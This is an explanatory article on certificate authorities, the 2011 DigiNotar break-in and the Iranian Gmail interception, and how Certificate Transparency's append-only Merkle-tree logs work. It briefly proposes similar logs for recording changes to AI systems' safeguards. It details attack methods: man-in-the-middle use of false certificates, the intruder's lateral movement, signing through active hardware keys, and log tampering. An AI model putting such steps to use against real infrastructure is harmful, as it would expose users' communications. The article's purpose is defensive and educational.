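# Certificate authority compromises, Certificate Transparency and public logs of authority over AI systems

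## How does a browser decide which website to trust?

A browser tells a bank's real site from an impostor's by checking its certificate, a statement that a given public key belongs to a given website, signed by an organisation the browser trusts, called a certificate authority (CA). Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public, append-only logs of these certificates, together with the browser rules that require the logs to be used. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs some of the logs, a team at Google developed CT in 2013 in response to attacks such as the 2011 break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar, which let attackers impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Logs of the same design might also let outsiders see decisions about AI systems, such as a change to a model's standing instructions or the lifting of its restrictions.

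Certificate Transparency (CT) supplements the web's older public key infrastructure (PKI) to make up for a weakness in it. The weakness is easiest to see by starting with the keys.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

To prove a website's identity, its owner starts with a key pair, two linked numbers that software generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Security depends on the private key being hard to work out from the public one.

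To make a digital signature, software takes a message and the private key and produces a short string of bytes. Other software checks the signature using the message and the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes, and a signature on one message fails the check for any other.

Messages can be very long, so the software first runs them through a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a string of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. Signing the hash is therefore as good as signing the whole message.

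None of this settles whose key it is. Anyone can generate a key pair and announce that it belongs to a bank.

### Certificates, roots and root programs

A certificate links a public key to a domain name. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reproduces a real one for a test website. The certificate contains a serial number, the site's domain name, a 256-bit public key, a start date of 21 April 2026 and an end date of 20 July, the issuer's name, and the issuer's signature over all of this. The issuer is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues more certificates than any other CA. Another field reads "CA:FALSE", which bars the holder from signing certificates for others. Browsers accept a signature on another certificate only if the signer's own certificate reads "CA:TRUE". Without this check, every website owner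 could act as a CA.

A CA has a root certificate, which it signs itself, and it uses the root's private key, its most important key, to sign a small number of intermediate certificates. It then uses the intermediates' keys to sign the certificates of ordinary websites, as Let's Encrypt did with this one. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) explains this division as a way to spare the root the work of signing. It also improves safety, since a CA can keep the root's key offline except when signing a new intermediate.

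No higher authority vouches for a root. A browser accepts a root because it is in the root store, a list that came with the software. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program that decides which roots go on the list. Google adds and removes roots "at its sole discretion", according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Chromium, the project behind Chrome. Google and Mozilla both require CAs to follow the Baseline Requirements, a set of rules from the CA/Browser Forum, whose members include CAs and browser makers.

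Mozilla's list is the easiest to count, because other software copies it. The curl project, which makes a download tool, publishes a copy called *CA certificates extracted from Mozilla*. It held 144 roots on 2 December 2025. According to Wilson (2026) in *March 2026 Mozilla News*, Mozilla planned that spring to remove 13 roots and stop trusting 11 more for websites. That leaves roughly 120, though some of those 24 may already have been missing from curl's copy and Mozilla may have added others since.

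There are fewer organisations than roots, because one CA can own several roots. Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* (2026), for example, lists four that belong to Amazon. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* will cap each owner at two from September 2027. The number of certificates that can sign other certificates is much larger. Cloudflare puts the total of publicly trusted roots and intermediates in the low thousands.

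### One connection to a bank

Suppose a customer types a bank's address into Chrome.

1. The browser looks up the bank's domain name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets a numerical address. It connects to whatever computer answers there.
2. That computer sends the bank's certificate and the intermediate certificate above it.
3. The browser compares the domain name in the certificate with the one the customer typed, and checks that today falls between the start and end dates.
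4. It then follows the signatures. The root's public key, which the browser already has, must verify the signature on the intermediate. The intermediate's public key must verify the signature on the bank's certificate.
5. Chrome also checks that the certificate permits this use, that the keys are strong enough, that no blocked CA appears in the chain, and that the certificate meets the rules on public logging. It consults a list of certificates that their CAs have withdrawn.
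6. The server signs a hash of the opening messages of this particular connection with its private key, and the browser checks the result against the public key in the certificate.
7. Browser and server, which have agreed on a fresh secret key along the way, use it to encrypt the customer's password and everything else that follows.

Step 6 matters because anyone can download the bank's certificate and send it to a browser, but only the bank's server can produce the signature. If a check fails, the customer normally sees a warning page instead of the bank's site.

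The seven steps establish only that the browser is connected to a server whose key a CA has linked to the domain name in the address bar. They don't check whether the site's operator is honest, so a fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate for it and pass all seven.

### How a CA checks an applicant

Everything above depends on the CA having verified, before signing, that the applicant controlled the domain. For most certificates, the CA checks nothing else. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), a study of how other systems link to domain names, reports that these domain-validated certificates make up 95 per cent of those in the public logs.

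The check is automated, so no one at the CA needs to look at the request. Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* describes the most common version at that CA. The CA sends the applicant a random token, and the applicant's software puts a file containing the token and a fingerprint of the applicant's account key at a fixed place on the website, where the CA's servers fetch it. An applicant can instead publish a specified record in the DNS, according to the documentation of Certbot, a program that handles the process for website owners. Only the person in control of the domain should be able to do either.

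The test runs over the same network that certificates exist to protect, so an attacker who can divert traffic between the CA and the website, even for a few minutes, can answer in the website's place. CAs now repeat the test from several points on the internet, so that the attacker would have to divert traffic in several places at once. Chromium counts this among the changes that reduce misissuance, the issuing of certificates that should not have been issued.

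The customer's browser can verify that a CA signed the certificate, but not that the CA ran the test first or ran it properly. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of the system, takes the main goal of the PKI to be that whenever a browser accepts a certificate, the CA has checked that its contents are true. The paper says the standard design "puts unverifiable trust into the CAs" to meet that goal.

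### What a false certificate is good for

Suppose an attacker gets a trusted CA to sign a certificate that links the bank's domain name to the attacker's public key, perhaps by tricking the CA or breaking into it. The attacker has the matching private key, so they can pass step 6.

The attacker can then use the false certificate in a man-in-the-middle attack. This requires a position on the path between customer and bank, such as control of a Wi-Fi router or an internet provider. When the customer's browser tries to reach the bank, the attacker's machine answers and presents the false certificate. The names match and the signatures lead to a root in the store, so the browser sets up an encrypted connection to the attacker. The attacker's machine opens a second connection to the real bank and passes messages between the two. It decrypts and reads each message, and may change the account number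 on a payment, before encrypting the message again and sending it on. The customer sees the bank's real pages under its real address, and the login looks ordinary to the bank.

To use a false certificate, an attacker must also bring victims to the wrong server, by controlling part of the network, corrupting the DNS answers they receive, or rerouting traffic between providers. Otherwise, a browser that looks up the bank's name will reach the bank's server and receive the bank's own certificate. Someone who controls the network but has no certificate the browser accepts can block the connection or record encrypted data, but any attempt to impersonate the bank produces a warning. False certificates are therefore most useful to those who already control other people's traffic, most obviously governments with influence over national telecoms companies.

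### As strong as the weakest CA

Normally any CA in the root store can vouch for any website, an arrangement Cloudflare calls "a castle with 150 doors". The browser has no record of which CA a bank chose, so a certificate from a company the bank has never dealt with passes the same checks as the real one. Choosing a careful CA therefore does not protect the bank from mistakes made by other CAs.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are fifty CAs and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in in any year. The chance that at least one suffers a break-in that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. One break-in is enough to put any website at risk, because a compromised CA can issue a valid certificate for any domain name, as *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity Based Zero Day Phishing Defense* (2025) points out.

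There are exceptions to the rule. Firefox accepts certain CAs only for certain domains, but curl warns that its copy of Mozilla's list lacks those limits, so programs that rely on the copy do not apply them. A domain owner can also publish a CAA record, a DNS entry that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. The record helps against an honest CA's mistakes but does much less against a break-in, because the CA itself checks the record before signing, and an intruder who controls the signing system can skip that check.

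### Revocation

A certificate can become dangerous before it expires. The website's private key may leak, or the CA may find that its domain check went wrong. The CA then revokes the certificate by adding its serial number to a signed list of certificates that nobody should accept any more. This does not change the certificate itself, so a thief's copy still carries a valid signature. Revocation therefore protects only people whose software checks the list.

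Checking whether a certificate has been revoked has proved surprisingly hard. APNIC downloaded a Let's Encrypt revocation list from April 2026 that held 1,562 serial numbers and was valid for nine days, so software with a saved copy could miss a new revocation for more than a week. Other lists run to almost 100 megabytes, according to Chromium. An alternative, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), lets a browser query the CA about a single certificate while it connects, but this takes time and reveals to the CA which sites people visit. Many programs also carried on as normal when they got no response, because otherwise a fault at the CA would have cut their users off from working websites. A man in the middle could therefore get these programs to accept a revoked certificate by blocking the query. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025.

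Browser makers now gather the lists of revoked certificates themselves and send users a condensed version. Chrome's version includes revoked CA certificates, as well as website certificates whose CAs gave a compromised key or a withdrawn privilege as the reason for revoking them. APNIC used a public tool to read Chrome's list and found only 1,081 serial numbers, but it could not be sure the tool shows everything Chrome uses.

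Revocation checking is worse outside browsers, particularly on Linux, which most servers run. Windows and macOS each have a shared service that downloads revocation lists, but Linux has none, as Alden reported in *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure* (2025). Each program would have to find the lists and keep them up to date itself, and many don't. Common cryptographic libraries can check for revocation, but a lot of software never uses that feature, and curl leaves its OCSP check off by default. On Windows, curl does check, and a user in the forum thread *Is there a CRL push infrastructure for Linux* showed it rejecting a revoked certificate. When a Linux user reported the gap to three projects that might have closed it, none considered it their responsibility. In December 2025, *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* announced upki, a tool to fill the gap, with support from Canonical,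 the company behind Ubuntu Linux. The core of upki was ready for testing in 2026.

The industry's main answer is to make certificates expire sooner. The longest lifetime browsers accept is due to fall to 47 days by 2029, and Let's Encrypt has begun to offer certificates that last six days. APNIC doubts that a cut from 90 days to 45 achieves much, because attackers now do their damage in minutes. That seems right for a quick theft, but a shorter lifetime still limits how long an attacker can use an unnoticed certificate to read someone's mail.

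Revocation also requires a CA to know which certificates it has signed, because the revocation list identifies them by serial number. A CA that has lost track of what it signed, as DigiNotar had in 2011, cannot list the certificates missing from its records.

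## What happened at DigiNotar?

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries and became a CA that browsers trusted worldwide. It issued website certificates, certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme, on which vehicle and land registration depended. In July 2011 an intruder used its signing systems to make at least 531 false certificates. One of them was then used to intercept the Google traffic of a very large number of people in Iran.

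*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account. It is the final report of Fox-IT, a Dutch security company. DigiNotar called in Fox-IT on 30 August 2011, and Fox-IT later worked for the Dutch interior ministry. The report's figures replace several in the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), which Fox-IT's chief executive had less than a week to write.

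### From a web server to the CA servers

DigiNotar kept its eight CA servers in a room behind interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad. It had also divided its network into 24 segments and put the servers in one that nobody could reach directly from the internet. The intruder got in over the network by moving from one segment to the next.

On 17 June the intruder took over two public web servers, which ran an old version of a website management program with known security holes. (F-Secure, a Finnish security company, found pages on the site that Turkish hackers had left in May 2009.) From there the intruder connected to a database server in the office network, probably with a password stored in a configuration file on one of the web servers. The intruder then used custom-made programs to get remote-desktop sessions, in which one computer controls another, through the firewall on the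 port normally used for encrypted web traffic.

Suspicious traffic first appeared in the CA segment early on 1 July. It came from a workstation that Fox-IT never examined, so nobody knows how the intruder got into the segment. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's account gave access to all of them. According to Prins, its password was easy to crack.

The intruder first tried to sign certificates on 2 July and spent about a week experimenting with the CA software. The intruder first succeeded at 13:05 on Sunday 10 July, with a certificate for *.google.com, which covers all of Google's subdomains. By midnight the intruder had issued 283 false certificates. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, the last batch apparently a repeat of the one before.

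The 531 certificates used only 53 different names, including those of Skype, Facebook, Twitter, the CIA, Mossad and Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Of these certificates, 187 carried the name of another CA's root. None of the 187 that Fox-IT recovered had the "CA:TRUE" setting that would have let the intruder use them to sign more certificates outside DigiNotar's systems.

### Why the hardware did not protect the keys

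Control of a CA server did not give the intruder a copy of any private key. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures itself so that no key leaves it unencrypted. To activate a key, an authorised employee put a smartcard into the device and entered a PIN.

Once a key was active, however, the CA server could get a signature on anything it sent to the module. Two people normally approved an application before the request reached the server, but the module could not check that they had. An intruder in control of the server could skip the approval and use the key without stealing it.

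The smartcards could have stopped the intruder from signing certificates only if the keys had been inactive during the break-in. On six of the eight servers, Hoogstraaten and colleagues found logs of automatically generated revocation lists, which warn browsers about bad certificates. A CA must sign each list, so its key had to be active whenever the software generated one, and whoever controlled the server could then use the key too. DigiNotar ran dozens of CAs for itself and its clients, and some of their keys were active all the time. Keys that staff activated only occasionally were also at risk, because a compromised server could hold a fraudulent request until the key was next activated.

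Fox-IT could clear only one CA, which served card payments in shops, because DigiNotar said that CA's smartcard had been in a vault throughout. The company had no record of when anyone had inserted or removed the other CAs' cards. The module kept its own log only briefly, and switching the device off erased it. DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to send the log to a separate server. Even an offline record of the smartcards' movements might have let Fox-IT clear a few more CAs.

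### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it found certificates that no customer had ordered. (The interim report's timeline gives 19 June, which Frantzen (2011) repeated in *DigiNotar audit*, but the report's main text and the final report both give 19 July.) By Prins's figures, DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, 332 in all. An outside security firm also reported on 27 July, and the company concluded that it had the intrusion under control. The next day it discovered that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked the status of one of the false certificates.

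DigiNotar still did not warn the browser makers. Mozilla complained in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) that some of the certificates DigiNotar had quietly revoked were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. The delay probably mattered a great deal. The mass interception in Iran began on 4 August, sixteen days after DigiNotar found the first false certificates. A browser maker can block a CA without knowing which of its certificates are false, and Google and Mozilla decided to do so within a day or so of hearing the news at the end of August.

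DigiNotar eventually defended itself by saying that an external audit had found in July that "all fraudulently issued certificates were revoked", according to Governance Now's *Google users in Iran targeted in certificate scam*. But 199 of the 531 fraudulent certificates that Fox-IT later counted had still not been revoked.

### The interception in Iran

One of the 199 was a certificate for *.google.com, made on the evening of 10 July. The first three checks on it came at the end of July from an Iranian address that had also connected to one of the hacked web servers. Heavy use of the certificate lasted from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked it on the evening of 29 August. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) therefore overstates the length of the attack, although the certificate existed for seven weeks.

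The attacker most likely brought people to the false site by flooding Iranian DNS servers with forged answers, which the servers stored and passed on until they expired. Fox-IT favours this explanation because the traffic rose and fell in sharp peaks. It would also explain why the attack affected people who sent their traffic abroad through a virtual private network (VPN) but still looked up domain names in Iran. Fox-IT could not confirm this explanation without knowing more about Iran's networks.

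The estimate of the number of victims comes from revocation checks. For each query, DigiNotar's OCSP server logged the time, the certificate's serial number and the sender's internet address. The log contains 654,313 queries about the Google certificate from 298,140 different addresses. The server answered "good" to all of them, even though DigiNotar had no record of the certificate, because "good" was then the standard answer for any serial number the CA had not revoked.

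The count of IP addresses is only a rough measure of the number of people. A household or office may share one address, while one person may use several in a month. Some older software, such as Internet Explorer 6, never sent these queries. The final report's summary places 95 per cent of the addresses in Iran, but its detailed chapter gives that as the share of queries. The interim report had put the figure above 99 per cent. The rest were mainly VPNs, proxies and Tor exit nodes, so many of the people using them were probably Iranian too.

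The attacker could have read these people's email and copied the cookies that kept them logged in, then used those cookies to get back into the mailbox later without a password. With access to someone's email, an attacker can also reset their passwords on other sites. Fox-IT didn't have the data from Google that it needed to tell how often any of this happened.

A new check in Chrome exposed the attack. Google had just given the browser a list of the CAs allowed to vouch for Google's own sites and a few others, and DigiNotar was not on the list for Google (Claburn, 2011, *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity*). On 27 or 28 August (accounts differ), a user in Iran called "Alibo" wrote on a Gmail help forum that he "saw a certificate warning in Chrome" (quoted in SC Media, *Iran may be behind yet another SSL certificate spoof*). He also posted the text of the certificate, and the security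 researcher Moxie Marlinspike confirmed that its signature was valid. Google acknowledged the attack on 29 August in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011). People using other browsers would probably have noticed nothing, and even Chrome's check did not cover most of the web.

### The link with Comodo

Another CA, Comodo, had suffered a similar attack earlier that year. Claburn reports that in March 2011 a hacker broke into two companies affiliated with Comodo and obtained certificates for Google, Mozilla, Skype, Windows Live and Yahoo. Browsers continued to trust Comodo. A script on one of DigiNotar's CA servers contained the phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", which had also appeared after the Comodo breach. On its own, this is weak evidence of a link, because the phrase was public by then and anyone could have copied it. But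 a person calling himself ComodoHacker claimed both break-ins and signed a small program with the Google certificate used in Iran, which only someone with access to its private key could do. He described himself as a 21-year-old student in Tehran, according to Silicon UK's *ComodoHacker Declares Private Cyber-War*. The signature does not establish who ran the interception.

### Records that the intruder could change

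When Alibo's certificate became public, DigiNotar's staff searched their CA software for its serial number and found nothing. To revoke the certificate, they had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one. Fox-IT later found the number in a deleted database file on one of the servers.

The CA software wrote its logs to the servers it ran on, and DigiNotar sent no copies to a separate log server. The intruder had full administrative rights on those servers and so could delete entries, restore an older version of a log or switch logging off. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that suspicious entries in these logs might point to the intruder's actions, but that the absence of such entries could not show that the intruder had done nothing.

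The surviving records were inconsistent. The logs listed 531 signings of obviously false certificates, but the databases held only 332 of these certificates. Alibo had supplied one more. The other 198 appeared only in the logs, which gave the name on each certificate but not the serial number DigiNotar needed to revoke it. The databases also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate anyone could find. Most or all of these may have belonged to false certificates, though software errors or abandoned requests could also have produced them. Fox-IT had no way to match these serial numbers to the names in the logs.

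The total of 531 false certificates is not reliable either. The count had already grown quickly once outsiders began asking. Mozilla first heard of a single certificate, and by 3 September The Register's *Dutch CA banished for life from Chrome, Firefox* (2011) was reporting more than 200 others. Fox-IT reached its figure by picking out certificates with strange names, such as those of foreign spy agencies, so it could have missed a false certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch firm, which would have looked like a normal sale. In the interim report, Prins saw no sign that the intruder had made more than 531, but the final report calls the total unverifiable.

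The clean logs on the server that issued government certificates were misleading. Prins reported that the log files had passed their integrity check and that he had found no deleted ones, but two unexplained serial numbers kept him from clearing the server. According to the final report, someone, presumably the intruder, turned off logging on the server at 02:13 on 2 July, and it did not resume until 10:12. The intruder was active on the CA servers that night. An integrity check can detect changes to the entries in a file, but it cannot recover events that the software never recorded. Fox-IT also could not rule out that the intruder had backed up the databases and logs, issued certificates and then restored the backup, which would have left no trace of the certificates.

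The break-in cast doubt on every certificate from the affected CAs, including those issued to customers years earlier. The CA software may have been able to make a near-duplicate of a genuine certificate, with the same name, serial number and dates but the intruder's public key, so an early date did not prove that a certificate was genuine.

The possibility of duplicates also limited DigiNotar's emergency remedy. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, the company changed its OCSP server to answer "revoked" for any serial number missing from its office records. This immediately covered the 198 lost certificates, but only for software that sent a query. Because a query contains only a serial number, the server would still have answered "good" for a duplicate of a genuine certificate. The only complete remedy was for browsers to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether.

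Fox-IT learned more from records kept elsewhere. The firewall's separate management server held almost 113 million log entries for June and July. These helped to date the intruder's movements, though Fox-IT left the integrity of the logs for later research. On one of the hacked web servers, investigators found that the intruder had once connected for about five seconds without the usual relay, revealing an IP address in Iran. This evidence was also incomplete. Two systems were too important to the Dutch tax and customs service to be shut down for examination, and Fox-IT did not secure the backup tapes, in line with the ministry's wishes.

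Fox-IT recommends that a CA keep its logs on a separate machine behind a one-way connection, so that an intruder on the CA server can't alter them. Such logs would have settled many of the doubts about DigiNotar's certificates. But the company could still have withheld what it found, and so could an AI company whose staff controlled both a model's safeguards and the records of changes to them.

### The end of DigiNotar

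The Dutch government's computer emergency team learned of the breach from its German counterpart on 29 August. At first the government tried to protect its own certificates. The team judged that DigiNotar issued these separately and that they were safe, and Mozilla agreed to exempt them from its ban, according to an extract from Mozilla's post on Launchpad, a site for software developers. On 2 September Fox-IT's early findings showed that the intruder had also breached the server behind the government certificates, and the government withdrew its assurance. On 3 September it publicly renounced its trust in DigiNotar, and a director acting on its behalf took over the company's operations. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* records that the government advised citizens not to log in to websites that used DigiNotar's certificates until these had been replaced.

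DigiNotar did not formally report the break-in to the police until 5 September, almost seven weeks after detecting it. By then the main browser makers had stopped trusting it. Mozilla made its removal permanent, citing the failure to notify and the unknown scope of the breach. Deleting the root was not always enough, because if another CA had also signed DigiNotar's key, a browser could follow that signature to a different trusted root and accept the certificate. Mozilla closed this route on 6 September by blocking DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediates by name (*Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates*, 2011).

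On 14 September, the Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures. The company filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day.

DigiNotar's certificates took longer to phase out because so many Dutch organisations depended on them. Frantzen reports that ministers, in a letter to parliament, suggested leniency for people who could not file their taxes on time because of the incident. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of the remaining public ones not until 1 November. The tax administration kept using its own certificates even after that, having taken extra security measures and accepted the remaining risk.

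## How does a public append-only log of certificates work?

On 22 November 2011, twelve weeks after Google acknowledged the attack on its users in Iran, Google engineers Laurie and Langley (2011) proposed putting every public website certificate on a record that anyone could read. Their paper, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, aimed to make it impossible, "or at least very difficult", for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge. They and a colleague, Emilia Kasper, turned the proposal into RFC 6962, an experimental standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in June 2013.

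The standard aims to make misissuance visible. Laurie, Langley and Kasper write in *Certificate Transparency* (2013) that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue". An intruder at a CA can still sign a false certificate, and a log will accept it as readily as a genuine one. But browsers that follow the scheme reject any certificate without evidence of logging. To get a false certificate past these browsers, the intruder must therefore submit it to a log, where the domain's real owner can find it.

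If this system had existed in July 2011, the false Google certificate would have had to appear in a public log within about a day of being issued, more than three weeks before the mass interception began. Google would still have had to look for it and get it blocked. The log would also have contained the serial number of every false certificate the intruder submitted. DigiNotar did not have the serial numbers for 198 of the false certificates.

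Google considered other remedies. One was pinning, which Chrome already used in the built-in list of approved CAs that had exposed the attack. Laurie explains in the magazine article *Certificate Transparency* that Google did not extend pinning to everyone because a site that lost its key would stay unreachable until its pin expired. Another idea was to have "notary" servers scan the web and report whether they had seen a certificate before, but they can't distinguish an attack from a site that has just renewed its certificate. Publishing the right keys in a secured version of the DNS would have shifted trust to domain registries, whose security record Laurie considers worse than the CAs'.

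Google also ruled out any scheme that, like OCSP, required the browser to contact another server before loading a page. The evidence of logging therefore had to arrive with the certificate.

### A tree of eight certificates

The simplest way to check a public log is to download all of it regularly, confirm nothing has disappeared since the last download, and compare copies with other people. Few people could do this for a log with billions of entries. A Merkle tree makes the same checks possible with a handful of hashes.

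Take a log with eight entries, each made up of a certificate and the time at which the log received it. The log's software starts by hashing each entry with a zero byte in front:

```
h(1) = SHA-256(0x00 || entry 1)
```

The sign || means that the software joins the two pieces end to end. It then joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs, puts a byte with the value one in front, and hashes the result:

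```
h(1-2) = SHA-256(0x01 || h(1) || h(2))
```

It repeats this step with the four new hashes, and then with the two that result, until a single hash remains, the root.

```
                       root
                 /              \
           h(1-4)                h(5-8)
          /      \              /      \
     h(1-2)     h(3-4)     h(5-6)     h(7-8)
     /   \      /   \      /   \      /   \
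  h(1)  h(2) h(3)  h(4) h(5)  h(6) h(7)  h(8)
```

Each hash depends on everything beneath it. If someone alters one character of certificate 3, h(3), h(3-4), h(1-4) and the root all change. The log's operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to the exact contents and order of the whole log.

Without the bytes at the front, a dishonest operator could join h(1) and h(2) and present the resulting 64 bytes as a log entry. That entry's hash would equal h(1-2), so the same root would fit both a log of eight certificates and a log of four meaningless strings. With the bytes in place, anyone would have to break SHA-256 to pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

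The number of entries is rarely a power of two. The left side of the tree gets the largest power of two below the total and the right side gets the rest, so a log of six entries splits into four and two. The hash of a completed block, such as h(1-4), then stays the same as the log grows.

### Proving that a certificate is in the log

Suppose someone has entry 3 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the log really contains the entry. The log supplies three hashes, h(4), h(1-2) and h(5-8), as an inclusion proof. The recipient computes:

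```
h(3)   = SHA-256(0x00 || entry 3)
h(3-4) = SHA-256(0x01 || h(3)   || h(4))
h(1-4) = SHA-256(0x01 || h(1-2) || h(3-4))
root   = SHA-256(0x01 || h(1-4) || h(5-8))
```

If the last line matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the tree. To fake a proof for a certificate that isn't in the tree, the operator would have to find hashes that lead from that certificate to a root that is already fixed, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

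An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A tree with 30 levels holds 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, while the log itself takes up terabytes.

### Proving that nothing has changed

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log at one moment. Showing that the operator has not changed or removed earlier entries requires a consistency proof, which links an old root to a new one.

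Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The log supplies h(1-4), h(5-6) and h(7-8). The reader uses two of these hashes to recompute the old root:

```
old root = SHA-256(0x01 || h(1-4) || h(5-6))
```

If this matches the saved root, the two hashes are the correct ones for the first six entries. The reader then uses the same two, with h(7-8), to compute the new root:

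```
h(5-8)   = SHA-256(0x01 || h(5-6) || h(7-8))
new root = SHA-256(0x01 || h(1-4) || h(5-8))
```

If this matches too, the new log contains the six old entries, unchanged and in the same order, followed by two more. If the operator had altered or deleted entry 2, the new tree would have a different h(1-4), so no single value could produce both roots. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for a billion entries needs at most 31 hashes.

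DigiNotar's intruder may have restored an old backup to hide false certificates. Doing the same to a Merkle tree log would work only if nobody outside had saved a root from between the backup and the restoration. Anyone who had could ask for a consistency proof, and the restored log could not produce one.

However, both kinds of proof refer to a particular root. An operator could keep two trees and sign different roots for different people, and each victim's proofs would still be valid. This attack is called a split view. Readers can detect it only by comparing roots with one another or relying on someone who does.

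### One certificate's path through the system

Suppose a bank orders a new certificate and the CA has confirmed that the bank controls the domain. The certificate has to carry evidence that it was logged, but it doesn't exist until the CA signs it, and adding the evidence afterwards would break the signature. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for designers of such systems, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

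Before issuing a certificate, the CA signs a precertificate and sends it to a log. The precertificate has the contents of the planned certificate plus an extra "poison" field that makes ordinary software reject it. The standard treats the CA's signature as binding, so a CA that signs a false precertificate has misissued even if it never issues the final certificate.

The CA must also send the intermediate certificates that connect the precertificate to a root. The log checks that the signatures lead to a root on its published list, and then stores the entire chain. Anyone may submit entries, so this requirement keeps out junk. It also prevents a CA from hiding its part in a bad certificate. The log does not check whether the bank ordered the certificate. It may even accept certificates that have expired or break technical rules, so that outsiders can see a CA's mistakes.

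The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT contains the log's identifier, the time in milliseconds, and a signature over the time and the certificate's contents. It is the log operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. According to Cloudflare, Chrome's policy limits this delay to 24 hours for logs of the original design, though logs typically update their trees every few seconds.

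Browsers require SCTs from more than one log, so the CA submits the precertificate to several. The CA then removes the poison field, adds the SCTs, signs the final certificate and sends it to the bank.

When a customer connects, the bank's server sends the certificate with the SCTs inside. The browser removes the SCTs from its copy to reconstruct the contents that each log signed, then checks each signature with a public key from its own list of logs, without contacting the logs. A server can also send SCTs separately while setting up the connection. Before version 148, Chrome also accepted them inside OCSP responses, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*.

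Meanwhile, the log has added the certificate to its tree and signed a new tree head. A monitor that follows the log fetches the new head, checks its signature, downloads the new entries and confirms that they produce the signed root. It then searches the entries for its clients' domain names, finds the bank's and sends an alert. If the bank did not order the certificate, it can use the CA's signature on it as proof of the misissuance and demand that the CA revoke it.

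The monitor has to read every entry, even if it is watching only one domain. A log could offer a search page, but the transparency.dev article *Transparency Logs* points out that the log could not prove that a search had returned every match. A monitor that relied on the search page could miss a certificate for the domain it watches.

### What each party has to trust

| Party | What it checks | What it takes on trust |
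|---|---|---|
| CA | The applicant controls the domain | The logs will keep their promises and remain acceptable to browsers |
| Log | The signatures lead to an accepted root | The CA checked the applicant properly |
| Browser | The CAs' signatures and the logs' signatures | The logs will add the certificate, and someone will look at it |
| Monitor | Every new entry, and consistency with the last tree it saw | The log shows everyone else the same tree |
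| Domain owner | Whether it ordered each certificate | The monitor reports every certificate, and the CA revokes the false ones |

A domain owner can depend less on others by running its own monitor, but it then has to download everyone else's certificates too. Whoever runs the monitor, the owner has to judge the certificates for its domain. According to transparency.dev, only the owner can tell for certain whether one is false, because a false certificate can be technically perfect. If the owner has no monitor or ignores the alerts, a fraudulent certificate can sit in the public log and still work.

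### Why browsers accept a promise

An SCT shows that someone with the log's private key signed a promise to add the certificate to the tree, but not that the log has added it.

Laurie and Langley first proposed a stricter design, in which every certificate would come with a full inclusion proof. The website's operator would collect the proof from the log after the next update of the tree. CAs found the wait unacceptable. To stay online through local failures, a log needed copies in several places, and all the copies had to agree on the order of entries before anyone could compute a root. According to Laurie, this would usually be quick but could take hours or days during an outage, and the CA could not issue the certificate in the meantime. A log can sign an SCT in less than a millisecond, once it has stored the certificate reliably enough that it won't be lost.

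Laurie also mentions a slower option than the original proposal, in which a log could withhold its proof until monitors had seen the certificate and had time to act against it. This would have come close to preventing misissuance, but CAs had already rejected a much shorter delay.

The compromise leaves two gaps. First, even if a log works properly, an attacker may be able to use a false certificate for up to the merge delay before it becomes visible, though the attacker cannot lengthen that period without the log's help. Second, and more seriously, someone who controls both a CA and enough logs, or has stolen their keys, can make a certificate that browsers accept and never add it to any public tree.

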